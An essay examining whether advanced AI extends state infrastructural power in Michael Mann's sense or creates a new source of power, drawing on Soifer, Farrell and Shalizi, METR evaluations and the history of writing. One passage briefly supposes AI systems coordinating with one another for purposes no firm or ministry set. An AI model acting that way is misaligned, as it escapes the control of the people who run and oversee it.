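# Advanced AI and the infrastructural power of the state

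## Mann's two kinds of state power and the question about AI

Infrastructural power is a state's capacity to penetrate the society it governs and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Michael Mann introduced the term to sociology in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), along with despotic power, which is what rulers may do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. The distinction helps explain how a modern democracy can be far gentler than an ancient empire yet far more present in people's lives.

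Mann's distinction also bears on whether a government that can use AI to read every file it holds and act on every case has gained more of a power it already had, or a new one. If AI is like writing, the census or the telegraph, it extends the state's reach but doesn't determine who directs the state or in whose interest. On this "amplifier reading", AI increases infrastructural power but is not a new source of power. Elections, courts and budgets should then still determine whether a stronger state is also a more arbitrary one, as they did when states acquired telegraphs. If AI instead lets rulers do without the people they used to depend on, or introduces systems that pursue their own aims, the old checks may be less effective.

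In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) take the deflationary side. They trace the idea of a superintelligence with its own interests to 1990s science fiction and consider it a scandal that this idea still shapes the debate. They do not expect even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly the human level, to bring about a bureaucracy without humans. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how one defines state power.

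### Despotic and infrastructural power

Mann noticed that people use "the power of the state" to mean two different things. To distinguish them, he separated the state elite from civil society. The state elite are the people who direct the state's central institutions. Civil society, in his usage, includes all organised groups based outside those institutions, so it covers companies, churches and classes as well as the charities and associations that the phrase now brings to mind.

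Despotic power is the range of actions that the state elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in civil society. The word "routine" matters. A president who has to get a budget through a legislature every year negotiates routinely; an emperor who worries about a revolt once in a generation does not. The Chinese emperor, as Son of Heaven, in principle owned the whole of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it. The Roman emperor's powers had almost no limit outside a few matters that nominally belonged to the Senate. Mann's image for such rulers is the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and gets her wish at once. (In Lewis Carroll it is the Queen of Hearts who shouts this, but Mann wrote Red Queen.)

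The image applies only when the victim is at hand. The Red Queen had despotic power but lacked infrastructural power. She had few means of finding and seizing people at a distance, so anyone who got out of her sight was fairly safe.

Modern states have plenty of infrastructural power. They can tax income and wealth at source, which Mann says no state before about 1850 could do. They can call up a mass of information about anyone, enforce their will within the day almost anywhere in their territory, and provide the wages, pensions and allowances on which most people live. If a Red Queen ran such a state, he thought, nobody between Alaska and Florida could hide from her. He was writing in 1984, when states relied less on networked computers to do these things than they do now.

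Mann argues that capitalist democracies have weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power. Voters, financiers and the law constrain their politicians. Richard Nixon may have paid no taxes, but he could not openly seize his opponents' property or have them killed. On Mann's account, people in Western countries who complain that the state has grown too powerful are complaining about its infrastructural power.

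Mann treats the two powers as independent dimensions, but he admits a connection. As a state's reach grows, it makes more binding rules and becomes more likely to act despotically towards individuals and perhaps towards marginal minorities. This is true even of democracies, which are strong against such people while being feeble against dominant groups. Mann gives this point only a few sentences, and his example is an official who decides in secret that somebody does not qualify for a benefit or for citizenship. The point deserves more weight in a discussion of AI, because a government might well want to use a machine to decide large numbers of individual cases like these.

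### Four kinds of state

Crossing the two dimensions gives four ideal types of state, which real states only approximate. The examples below are the closest in Mann's article.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: a twelfth-century European kingdom | Bureaucratic: twentieth-century Britain |
| High despotic power | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

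A feudal king had little of either power. Magnates, clerics and towns supplied what administration there was, under contract, and kept control of it. Mann estimates that even the strongest European states in the twelfth century took less than 2 per cent of national product, though national product in that period can't be measured. They raised armies of at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only 30 days, and had no regular way of taxing.

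Rome had its own governing agents and an emperor whom hardly anyone could lawfully refuse, so it ranks high on the despotic dimension. But it struggled to govern over long distances. Before Alexander, an army in the Near East could march about 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies, and the Romans may have extended this to nearly 100. To go further, an army had to bargain with local allies for food and fodder. Governing a province day by day, without an army camped in it, took even more bargaining, so even the most powerful emperors ruled through local notables and had much less control than a map of the empire suggests.

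In the table, Britain represents capitalist democracies in general. Mann hesitated over the label "bureaucratic" because of its unpleasant associations. He kept it because a bureaucracy can organise a great deal but cannot set its own goals. Groups in civil society make the decisions, and the state's machinery enforces them. An AI system would fit that description rather well if it did what its operators told it, but not at all if it had aims of its own.

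The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany tended towards the authoritarian type, in which all significant power has to pass through the state's chain of command and rival groups cannot escape its reach. Mann doubts that either state had both despotic and infrastructural power in full. They probably gave up some infrastructural reach for despotic freedom, and he points out that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain, which was despotically weak but could rely on people to participate. If he is right, despotism reduces a state's reach, at least when that reach depends on people who can withhold effort.

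Infrastructural power is not inherently democratic. The article *State Power and Staying Power* attributes the survival of some authoritarian regimes largely to their states' ability to coerce rivals, extract revenue, register citizens and make people dependent on the state. Democracies do most of these things too. A population register is equally useful for sending out pensions and for finding dissidents.

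Mann draws two historical patterns from the table. Infrastructural power has grown over five thousand years, moving states to the right in the table. It grew in agrarian societies as well as industrial ones, with the help of techniques such as literacy, coinage and faster communication. Despotic power has risen and fallen without any trend, moving states between the rows. Non-despotic states existed in Mesopotamia in the late fourth millennium BC, in Phoenicia and Greece, in the medieval city republics and in the modern world, and each of those periods also had despots. Mann thinks the level of despotic power depends chiefly on whether groups in civil society keep control of the central institutions they helped to build.

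In these terms, the amplifier reading makes two claims. The first, which almost everyone would accept, is that AI can move a state to the right. The second is that AI does not, by its own operation, push the state down into the despotic row. Evidence that AI makes administrations faster or better informed supports the first claim but doesn't bear on the second, so a critic can accept all of it and still dispute the reading.

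### Power over society and power through it

Mann returned to the distinction in the second volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1993), where he described despotic power as power "over" society and infrastructural power as power "through" it. Ralph Schroeder recounts this in his introduction to *An Anatomy of Power* (2006), a volume of essays on Mann's sociology. The prepositions improve the distinction. An elite has power over society when it gets its way against groups it keeps at a distance, whereas power through society works by coordinating what people are already doing. When an employer deducts income tax from wages and sends it to the treasury, the state is using the firm's payroll to collect money it would otherwise struggle to collect.

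Mann draws a related distinction, taken from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, between distributive and collective power. Distributive power is the power A has over B, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Collective power is the power people gain over nature or third parties by cooperating. Schroeder pairs infrastructural power with collective power. Roads, schools and reliable weights and measures can enable both the state and its subjects to do more, which is one reason groups in civil society have so often been willing to pay for them.

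The 1993 volume also places more emphasis than the 1984 definition on how infrastructure lets society influence the state, as well as the reverse. In Schroeder's summary, the European state reached its greatest size relative to civil society between 1780 and 1815, when war drove taxation and conscription to a peak. Over the following century it took on many more functions, yet shrank relative to civil society. State and society became more closely connected, and social groups could now press their demands through the institutions that the state had extended towards them. The state grew stronger as it took in citizens and classes, but it also lost coherence because no single regime at the top controlled all of its new functions.

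A channel that the state builds to issue commands can also carry people's demands back to it. If a ministry sets up a national school system to teach one language and one version of history, it then has an office in every town. Parents who dislike the curriculum know whom to blame, teachers have a common employer to bargain with, and a quarrel over a village school can become a question for the national parliament. Mann described the general process in 1984, writing that each dispute the state's institutions regularly settle draws the struggle onto the territory of the state as a whole.

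This is one point where the comparison between AI and older infrastructure might not hold. In the school example, influence on the state depends on people (parents, teachers, local inspectors) who can refuse, complain or organise. An AI system that decides cases without a clerk might preserve the state's reach into society but weaken that influence. AI might also strengthen it if it lets ordinary claimants write appeals that only lawyers could write before. Neither outcome follows from the definition of infrastructural power.

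State power is only one part of Mann's theory. He holds that people control one another through four kinds of organised network, which he calls the sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological networks include churches and mass movements. Economic power belongs to classes and firms, military power to whoever organises violence, and political power to the state, whose authority extends from a centre to a border. Most social theorists would recognise three of the four, but the separation of military from political power is Mann's own and remains contentious, since modern states usually control the armies. The networks overlap, and none of them coincides with "society" as a whole. Schroeder concludes from this that power always sits in some organisation, and that an ideology has no effect unless a network carries it. He finds this rule useful for deflating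 large claims about ideas. Applied to AI, it suggests establishing which organisation runs a model, on whose computers and for whom, before asking how much power the model has.

### State capacity, legibility and the problem of measurement

Writing about governments and technology often uses two related terms that differ from infrastructural power. State capacity, the broader of the two, is a state's ability to achieve its aims, whatever they are. Political scientists usually measure it by taxation, administration and coercion. A government that borrows cheaply abroad and buys a good navy has capacity in this sense, even if it can hardly collect taxes in its own hill country.

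Legibility is a narrower concept. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term for how far people, land and activity appear in records that officials can use, as they do once a country has fixed surnames, house numbers and a land register. Legibility helps a state to act, but an office may know exactly who owes what and have nobody to send to collect it. AI can greatly increase legibility without a matching increase in action. For example, a model that summarises a million old case files makes them legible, but the state may still do nothing about the people in them.

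In *State Infrastructural Power*, Hillel Soifer (2008) complained that scholars often apply the concept of infrastructural power but seldom define or measure it carefully. He found three different approaches within Mann's own definitions.

One approach treats infrastructural power as the capabilities of the central state. Tax revenue is a natural measure, though Soifer warns that resources and capabilities are different. A ministry can have money without being able to do much with it. A second approach focuses on territorial reach, meaning where in the country the state's institutions operate. One could count police posts in each district, since a national average would hide the differences between districts. Soifer cites political scientist Deborah Yashar's argument that the Peruvian state has never effectively controlled the Amazon, whatever it could do in Lima. The third approach focuses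 on how the state changes the way people live and think. One measure might be how far public schooling altered pupils' understanding of their nation.

The choice between these can change the verdict on the same state. Soifer compares two studies of Mexican education after the revolution. Mary Kay Vaughan studied relations between teachers and local communities. Matthias vom Hau studied relations between teachers and the education ministry, and he judged the state more successful in some of its aims than Vaughan had. Soifer considers their findings compatible and thinks they can be combined, because the two scholars studied different stages in carrying out policy, from the minister's decision to the village classroom, and both were clear about which stage they meant.

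In a note Soifer even offers a formula, on the assumption that someone could put numbers on all three aspects and that each counts equally:

infrastructural power = state capabilities × territorial reach × effects on society

Because the three terms are multiplied rather than added, a very capable capital cannot make up for an absent provincial administration. If any term is zero, the product is zero. A government that doubles its central capabilities with AI therefore doubles its infrastructural power only if the other two terms stay the same. A model in Lima can read every existing file on the Amazon, but in a province where the state has no offices and keeps no records, the state's infrastructural power is still zero.

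The formula has a flaw, which Soifer acknowledges. Capabilities and reach must exist before the state acts, whereas effects appear only afterwards. Anyone who measures a state's power by its effects cannot then explain those effects by its power. Claims about AI in government face the same difficulty in reverse. A ministry's spending on AI is easy to count and gives some indication of its resources, but most of the argument is about what the spending changed for the people affected, which is harder to find out.

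Soifer also objects to treating state power as uniform, as if a state that can tax must also be able to police and teach. AI may make this assumption more misleading, because software can check tax returns from one building, but keeping order in a street still requires people or machines to be there.

### What "advanced AI" means in late 2026

Advanced AI here means general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates models by their time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original plot, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*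 (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. The trend is more certain than the figure for any one model. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Most of the tasks involve software, and models do worse on work that cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations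 and that its staff considered none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. For government casework, these limits may matter more than the length of the task. A benefits office could not defend a system that got half its cases right, and some of its cases depend on whether to believe a claimant, which no program can mark as correct or incorrect.

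## The argument that AI is a technique of power and not a source of it

The amplifier reading borrows a point that Mann made about much older inventions. Literacy, coinage and the telegraph helped states to penetrate society, but merchants and priests could use them too, and he found virtually no technique that belongs by its nature to the state or to its rivals. With two further claims about AI, the argument runs as follows:

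1. A source of power is an organised network with a reach of its own. A technique is a method that any such network can use.
2. States work through military, economic and ideological means and have none peculiar to themselves. Their autonomy comes from territorial centrality: their authority radiates from one centre and stops at fixed borders.
3. AI performs work that states already do.
4. Armies, firms, churches and states can all use AI.

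Therefore AI extends the infrastructural power of states and adds no new source of power.

Few people would dispute that AI extends infrastructural power if it does the state's work better or more cheaply and officials adopt it. Whether it also adds a source of power depends on what counts as a source. The argument has a gap on this point, because all four premises could be true and the conclusion still false.

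### What makes something a source of power

The American sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, stresses that Mann picked his sources for "the particular organizational means each possesses to attain human goals", not by asking what people want most. In *Response to the critics*, Mann (2016) added that each source generates its own networks and develops by its own logic, so none can be reduced to another. A church passes this test because it recruits, teaches and disciplines people across lands that no single king controls. The alphabet doesn't, because priests, traders and tax collectors all use it without forming an organisation of people who write.

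By the same test, present-day AI looks like a technique. A language model has no members, and somebody has to pay for it, run it and give it access to files before it affects anyone. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) similarly denies that AI drives social change autonomously. It locates power in the control of finance, supply chains, cloud platforms and standards, and organisations hold that control.

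Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute only partly supports this argument. They call AI a "social technology", a systematic means of reorganising relations among people, and their earlier examples include markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Mann would not class all of these as techniques, since markets make up a large part of economic power and a bureaucracy is an organisation. If AI is comparable to a market, it may be closer to a source of power than the amplifier reading allows. Farrell and Shalizi also observe that a language model creates a relation between its users and the people who wrote its training text, which is a network of a kind. But unlike the company that runs the model, a novelist whose book went into the training data can't give users orders or refuse them anything.

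Applying the argument to powers that Mann counts as sources reveals a gap. Military power is a source because some organisations specialise in armed force, even though firms, churches, criminals and states can all use it. The state has no means of its own, but political power is still a source because of how the state is organised. AI could therefore do familiar work and be available to everyone, yet still become the basis of a source. To rule this out, the argument needs a fifth premise, that no distinct network with its own reach and logic has formed around AI. This seems true at present. AI companies raise capital, sell access and compete for customers, which makes them economic organisations much as telegraph companies were. The premise would stop being true if, for example, AI systems began to coordinate with one another for purposes that no firm or ministry had set.

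### How many sources there are

In the 1984 article, Mann named three kinds of means (military, economic and ideological) and wrote that the state uses them all, "adding no fourth means peculiar to itself". *The Sources of Social Power* (Mann, 1986) lists four sources, the fourth being political power. The two counts are compatible because the article lists the means that states use and the book lists the kinds of organisation that hold power.

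Some critics think the fourth source is an illusion. The historian Perry Anderson objected that the state has no distinctive form of power, because its power rests on a mixture of force and belief. In a preface to the 2012 edition, Mann replied that one could say the same of landlords and capitalists. They own land and factories, he argued, and the law similarly gives whoever controls a state something like ownership of the social relations inside its borders. He accepted that states first arose from particular combinations of the other three sources, but he did not think those sources could explain how states, once they existed, confined much of social life within their territories.

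Other critics would treat military power as part of political power. The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi associated lethal force and fear with states rather than with armies. Mann found this bizarre and answered that most states seldom kill people to enforce their rules, while guerrillas and criminal gangs kill without being states. Mann did narrow his definition from concentrated coercion to concentrated lethal violence, since an employer who threatens to sack a worker is also using coercion. Domhoff gives four historical reasons for keeping the two kinds of power separate: the original states had little or no military capability, most later states did not control every armed force on their territory, some armies went conquering without any state's direction, and even an army that officially obeys the government is separate enough to overthrow it. Schroeder remains unpersuaded and counts three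 sources of power.

This dispute matters to the argument about AI. If military power is part of state power, an army that acquires AI makes the state stronger. If the two are separate, acquiring AI might instead strengthen the generals against the ministers.

Two other proposals look more threatening to the amplifier reading because they would make technology a source of power or part of one, but a defender of that reading could accept both and still say that AI adds no *new* source. Schroeder (2016), in *Mann's globalizations and their limits*, argues that "technoscientific culture" is a source of power in its own right. Heiskala (2016), in *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions*, expands the four sources to six by adding natural power and "artefactual" power, the power of made things. Under either proposal, AI would belong to a source of power, but so would the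 steam engine and the telegraph, and that source would be centuries old.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites Mann but departs further from him. It lists five "modalities" of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Epistemic power determines what people accept as fact, and the paper argues that whoever has it also gains in the other four. Mann would presumably class this as ideological power, but it fits that category poorly. The main examples of ideology in his early volumes are religions, and Schroeder reports the complaint that Mann left scientific knowledge out of his account of the rise of the West. An official who asks a model whether a village has flooded is looking for a fact, which has little in common with religious belief. Still, a weakness in Mann's category of ideology isn't evidence that AI has created a new category of power. The paper's more radical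 step is to treat AI as a power centre alongside the state, enterprises and people. That would contradict the fifth premise, but AI would have to be an actor, and a new list of modalities can't establish that it is.

### Territorial centrality

Mann argued that even if states have no means of their own, they are not merely tools of whoever owns those means, such as the capitalist class. He gave a three-step account of how an organisation can become independent while using borrowed means.

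Mann first argued that large societies come to need some binding rules, especially to protect life and property, because custom, exchange and force can't keep order among strangers indefinitely. The people who make and enforce those rules are then hard to do without. He next argued that states do many jobs at once. They keep order, fight wars, maintain roads and currencies, and redistribute resources. Each job pleases a different set of groups, and a state elite can play these groups off against one another. But Mann remarked that any ruthless committee chair can do the same, so he looked for what distinguishes the state's power from the chair's.

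His answer was that only the state issues binding rules from one centre to everyone inside a fixed border. General Motors ruled the assembly of cars, wherever it could sell them, and some of the life chances of its workers, shareholders and customers, but it did not rule the land around Detroit. Religions spread through networks of believers and cross borders easily. Armies can punish disobedience at a great distance but can control daily life only near their troops and supply routes. Capitalists, bishops and generals may set up a state and watch it closely, but they can't do its job without organising themselves in the same way, so they struggle to take back the resources they have given it.

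Mann hypothesised from this that states gain infrastructural power when central organisation of a territory is useful and nobody else can supply it, and that they gain despotic power when the groups that found that organisation useful lose control of it.

The first hypothesis implies that a technique strengthens the state in particular only if it makes central organisation more useful. Feudal cavalry and castles instead favoured local lords, and market exchange also encourages decentralisation. AI could work in either direction. A national tax office benefits from one system that reads every return in the country. But a province or a large company that can now do its own legal and statistical work may need less from the central government.

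AI services are not territorial either. A company can offer the same model in dozens of countries, so in this respect it resembles General Motors more than a government. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) predicts that algorithms will expand governing capacity, but warns that a state may have formal authority over digital systems without the technical means to exercise it. The problem is often worst in the Global South, where states rely on infrastructure they do not control and on systems designed and held accountable elsewhere. Such a state might answer its citizens faster while depending on systems outside its borders to do so. The second premise explains well why states are autonomous, but it does not show that AI will make them more so.

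### AI and the four logistical techniques

Mann described the growth of infrastructural power as growth in the logistics of political control, and gave four examples of techniques that had helped it grow. Comparing AI with these techniques is one way to check whether it does work that states already do.

| Technique | What it gave the state | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour, coordinated from the centre | Specialised units that act together, such as infantry, cavalry and artillery under one command | Software can split a task, assign the parts and combine the results, with fewer people employed to coordinate |
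| Literacy | Messages that stay the same in transit, and a stored record of laws and obligations | Software can search, summarise, translate and draft text in quantities no staff could read |
| Coinage, weights and measures | Exchange between strangers, with the state as guarantor of value | Faster estimates of what a house or a harvest is worth, and faster checks of invoices, but no guarantee |
| Fast communication and transport | Orders, officials and troops that arrive sooner | Quicker reading of and replies to messages, better routing, and vehicles without drivers |

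The match is closest for literacy, because offices have stored far more text than anyone can read and AI makes much of it usable. It is weakest for coinage, because people accepted a coin on the strength of the authority behind it, and a more accurate valuation doesn't supply that authority. The telegraph had already removed most of the delay in sending messages over long distances, but AI can shorten the remaining delay, which is the time the recipient takes to read a message and act on it.

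Judging a case and acting on it fits none of Mann's four techniques very well. Suppose a widow applies for a pension, and her marriage certificate comes from a town whose registry has burned down. Literacy preserves the pension rules and her letter. The division of labour sends the letter to the right desk, and a fast post gets it there by morning. Somebody still has to decide whether to believe her and then order the payment. Mann's list leaves this work out because the state's agents did it, and they were users of the techniques, not a technique themselves. An AI agent that reads the letter, weighs the evidence and issues the money does the official's job, whereas writing only improved the official's tools.

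A defender of the argument could reply that states have always judged cases, so AI that judges them is doing work states already do. That keeps the third premise true as worded, but the defender must then give up the comparison with writing and the telegraph, neither of which could replace a magistrate. Another reply is that AI is one more specialised unit under central command, as artillery was. But artillery differed from AI in that it needed gunners, who could desert.

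The best reply is that offices mechanised judgment long ago. A customs tariff or a points table lets a clerk settle a case with little discretion, and software that applies the table is the same old technique, only faster. This reply probably holds for most routine cases, but it doesn't hold for the widow's, which is the kind of case where current models are least dependable. Farrell and Shalizi explain in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a statistical model trained to do well on average gives up some accuracy in rare situations to gain accuracy in common ones, and that its output may not show when a situation is rare.

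So the third premise holds for most of what AI does in an office but is weaker where AI takes over decisions. This matters to Mann's theory because officials have also carried the state's techniques into the rest of society. Mann wrote that in agrarian empires the state's agents continually "disappeared" into civil society and took the state's resources with them. Lieutenants turned land grants into family estates, and officials treated the fruits of office as their own. Literacy and coinage spread beyond the state in a similar way. An AI agent has no family and doesn't retire into private life, so this route would narrow if such systems replaced many officials.

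### Use and control

The fourth premise relies on other ways that techniques spread, both from the state to society and from society to the state. Literacy began in the storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states and later spread to traders and village priests, while the Soviet state used methods of accounting and surveillance like those that capitalist firms had pioneered. Today's general-purpose AI models have mostly spread from firms to the state, since companies developed them and governments then became customers.

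*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) treats this as a reason to reject the whole picture. It argues that AI's form of power neither derives from the state nor needs authorisation by law, and that AI sometimes bypasses the state altogether, except as a buyer. If that is right, worrying about AI in the hands of bad governments is misdirected. The paper has a fair point about where AI's power comes from, but this doesn't show that AI is a new source of power. General Motors' control over car assembly didn't come from the state either, and Mann's theory easily accounts for General Motors as an economic organisation. The paper compares AI's power with "governmentality", the philosopher Michel Foucault's name for the methods by which modern authorities manage populations. It describes those methods both as techniques and as a source of power, whereas Mann's vocabulary at least distinguishes the two.

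A more serious difficulty is that a group can use AI without controlling it. A scribe who left the palace could still read and write, but a ministry or a church that rents a model from a company can use it only as long as the company and its government permit. Gane (2026) describes AI infrastructure as both widely diffused and aligned with concentrated private ownership and state purchasing. Open-weight models are closer to the alphabet, since anyone can download and keep them, but running a large one requires expensive computers.

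Dependence on suppliers is not unique to AI. Stokols and Kollar (2025), in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*, use the cases of Thailand and Taiwan to argue that a state's infrastructural power depends on key domestic firms. Premise 4 is therefore true of who can use AI but doubtful of who controls it. This is enough to show that the state has no monopoly on AI, but showing that AI will spread as evenly as writing eventually did would take much more.

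### Whether a large enough increase changes the kind

Someone could accept every premise so far and still object that scale matters. A technique that multiplies the state's reach a thousandfold may produce a different sort of state, whether or not we call it a source of power.

Mann faced this problem with industrialisation and left it open. He saw a recurring dialectic in agrarian societies. Despotic states developed new techniques, lost control of them to civil society, and later found new uses for central coordination, which restarted the cycle. Sometimes civil society began the cycle instead. Then came railways, telegraphs and modern administration, and the state's penetration of its territory grew exponentially for a century and a half. The Soviet Union could control its provincial agents as no earlier state could. Mann asked whether the dialectic had ended, with states now able to keep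 whatever they acquired. He did not know whether the Soviet state stood above society or was mainly the place where society's strongest groups fought and compromised. He could not settle the matter for the West either, and he suspected that the answer might need a longer historical perspective than his generation had.

Mann had sounded more certain a few years earlier. In *States, Ancient and Modern*, Mann (1977) argued that the state had been substantially autonomous from the class structure until industrial capitalism dramatically changed the relationship between state and society. This case shows that "no new source of power" and "no change of kind" are separate claims, because the four sources of power stayed the same in the nineteenth century while, on Mann's account, the relations among them changed. It does not prove that a technique alone can transform the state, since industrial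 capitalism was much more than a set of techniques and reorganised economic power itself.

In Schroeder's reading of Mann, industry and capitalism revolutionised collective power without fundamentally transforming distributive power, the power of some people over others. AI might do the same. But if states could keep the best systems to themselves, AI would transform distributive power too, because the technology would no longer spread from the state into the rest of society, as techniques of power do in Mann's cycle.

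There may also be a threshold in what a state can see. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (2025) examines the consequences of states moving from statistics to AI as their means of "seeing" their subjects. With statistics, a ministry can estimate that 8 per cent of claims in a district are false. Using a model, it can also assign a probability to each claimant by name, which gives officials particular people to act on. Officials could always investigate one person closely, so each step is familiar, but doing it to everyone at once is less familiar. The premises are compatible with such a break but don't predict one.

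### Absolute and relative reach

People who say that AI will make the state more powerful may mean either of two things. The state's absolute reach increases if it can do more than it could before. Its relative reach increases if it can do more compared with what groups outside it can do to organise, evade or resist. If a police force doubles its investigations while fraudsters triple their output, its absolute reach has increased but its relative reach has fallen.

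A little arithmetic makes the difference clear. Let *S* stand for the state's reach and *C* for the capacity of civil society, and suppose that AI multiplies the first by *a* and the second by *b*. Then:

new relative reach = (*a* / *b*) × (*S* / *C*)

If AI triples both the state's reach and civil society's capacity, the state can do three times as much, but its relative position is unchanged. If AI triples the state's reach and doubles civil society's capacity, the state's relative reach rises by half. If it triples the state's reach but quadruples civil society's capacity, relative reach falls by a quarter, even though the state can still do three times as much as before. Premise 3 gives a reason to expect *a*, the multiplier on the state's reach, to be greater than 1, and premise 4 gives a reason to expect the same of *b*, the multiplier on civil society's capacity, but the argument does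 not establish which is larger.

Mann made the same point about earlier techniques, arguing that none of them necessarily changes the relationship between a state and its civil society. He judged that Western states in 1984 were in much the same position relative to their civil societies as they had been before the growth in logistics. Banks and multinational corporations still limited them in ways similar to their predecessors more than a century earlier. Soviet rulers also had telephones and filing cabinets, but their relations with society were very different. The comparison suggests that techniques alone didn't determine that relationship, though both systems still had to work through large numbers of human officials.

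*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how far a state's absolute power can diverge from its power relative to society. It uses language models to score the power of states and societies over time. The approach follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the two are roughly in balance. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with about 3.2 for both, while Colombia in 2019 gets about 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. By these scores, the Colombian state is nearly 80 per cent more powerful than the Congolese one but slightly weaker relative to its own society. A language model's scores are rough, and it is debatable whether one scale can measure both state and social power, but the distinction between absolute and relative power does not depend on the exact numbers.

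Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also apply Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor to artificial general intelligence in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They see danger on both sides of the corridor. AI could give states the capacity for unprecedented surveillance and control (*a* outruns *b*, in the terms used above), or it could spread so quickly to others that states lose legitimacy and the ability to govern (*b* outruns *a*). Both outcomes are compatible with AI being a technique.

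Even *b* simplifies, because it averages over groups that may fare very differently. A bank with its own AI staff may be better able to resist the tax office than before, while a pensioner with a disputed claim is worse off.

A state's absolute reach matters even when its reach relative to civil society stays the same. Mann thought that as states extended their infrastructure, they drew conflicts to the national level, even where civil society defeated every attempt at despotism. An AI-equipped administration could have a similar effect without making its rulers any freer to ignore the public.

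Whether rulers become freer to ignore the public depends on whether civil society can keep control of the state's central institutions. On Mann's second hypothesis, this depends on how much capacity groups outside the state have compared with those inside it. Classifying AI as a technique does not establish how the two compare. The classification therefore supports the amplifier reading's claim that AI increases infrastructural power, but not its further claim that elections, courts and budgets still determine despotic power.

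## Writing, the census and the telegraph as earlier extensions of the state's reach

Earlier techniques that extended the state's reach offer some evidence on whether a longer reach frees rulers from the people they answer to. If despotism had grown each time a government learned to write, count its subjects or send messages faster, there would be reason to doubt the amplifier reading even before considering AI. The relevant questions for each technique are which task became easier, who still had to do the rest of the work, who else acquired the technique, and whether rulers had fewer people to answer to afterwards.

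### Writing

The earliest scribes were bookkeepers who, according to Mann, worked in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states and used picture-signs to record who possessed what and who owed what to the community. A storekeeper can remember the debts of a few dozen households but not of a few thousand, so writing made it easier to keep track of obligations. The records also made people more dependent on the temple, because a farmer whose claim to a field was recorded on a clay tablet there had to deal with the temple whenever a neighbour disputed it.

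Scribes later simplified the signs into a cuneiform script that spelled out syllables, but still served the state. The Akkadian empire of the third millennium BC and its successors relied on scribes to keep justice and communication consistent over long distances. Mann thinks literacy in this period supported despotism, apparently in alliance with a class of property owners.

Around 1000 BC, alphabetic script and parchment became common. An alphabet has a few dozen letters at most, while cuneiform had hundreds of signs, so a trader could learn it without years of scribal training. The pioneers in the use of writing were now peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Arameans, Phoenicians and Greeks, who lived in loose federations of small states. Their power came to rival that of the empires. Mann argues that writing at first supported despotism but later undermined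 it, because states could not keep control of the techniques they invented.

The reversal in Mann's account took about two thousand years, and the historical record only partly fits it. Mann places the "primitive democracy" of the Mesopotamian cities in the late fourth millennium BC, when temple scribes also began to write, so writing served cities without despots before it served Akkad. Nor did the alphabet end despotic empires. Mann classes Persia and Rome among them, and both governed with alphabetic scripts. Persian officials conducted much of their correspondence in Aramaic, the language of one of the trading peoples on his list. The alphabet gave small states and merchants a tool that only large bureaucracies had possessed, but emperors used it too. Because the same technique accompanied both kinds of regime, this record supports the amplifier reading more than Mann's neater version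 does.

Recent work on early states makes it hard to treat writing, or any other single technique, as what made a state. In *Historical Government*, Heldring (2025) used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to compare the communities scholars usually list as the first states with communities they leave out. Some of the supposed first states had no bureaucrats and nobody in charge, and some of the excluded communities looked very similar to those on the list. The dispute is partly about definitions. Heldring calls any stable political community that provides public goods a state, whereas Mann requires separate institutions with their own staff, so some of Heldring's cases would probably not count as states for Mann.

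Another of Heldring's results is harder to dismiss by changing definitions. At every level of political complexity, communities were at least as likely to become simpler or disappear as to stay where they were or grow more complex. The long rise of infrastructural power therefore can't be explained by individual states adding one technique to another. The techniques must have outlived the states that used them. Mann believed roughly this, citing the Greeks and Phoenicians, who took over the methods of Near Eastern despots, and Christian Europe, which took over Rome's. Counting rises and falls doesn't answer the main question of whether writing helped states to last.

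### What better records could not do

Writing made it easier to keep records and send instructions, but it did not help supply an army. Mann puts the limit of a march without outside supplies at 60 to 75 miles, so even a literate ruler in the ancient Near East could threaten only the land within that distance unaided. A circle with a radius of 75 miles covers about 17,700 square miles, slightly more than Denmark. The Romans may have managed nearly 100 miles, which would have let them cover about 31,000 square miles from one base, or under 2 per cent of their empire at its largest. Beyond that range, the emperor's letters arrived long before his soldiers could, and local notables had some choice in how far to follow his instructions.

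The limit held in Europe until the eighteenth century. Mann attributes its end to a massive rise in farm productivity, which let armies find food over much wider areas. At least for sending troops, this rise extended the reach of these states more than several thousand years of improvements in record-keeping had.

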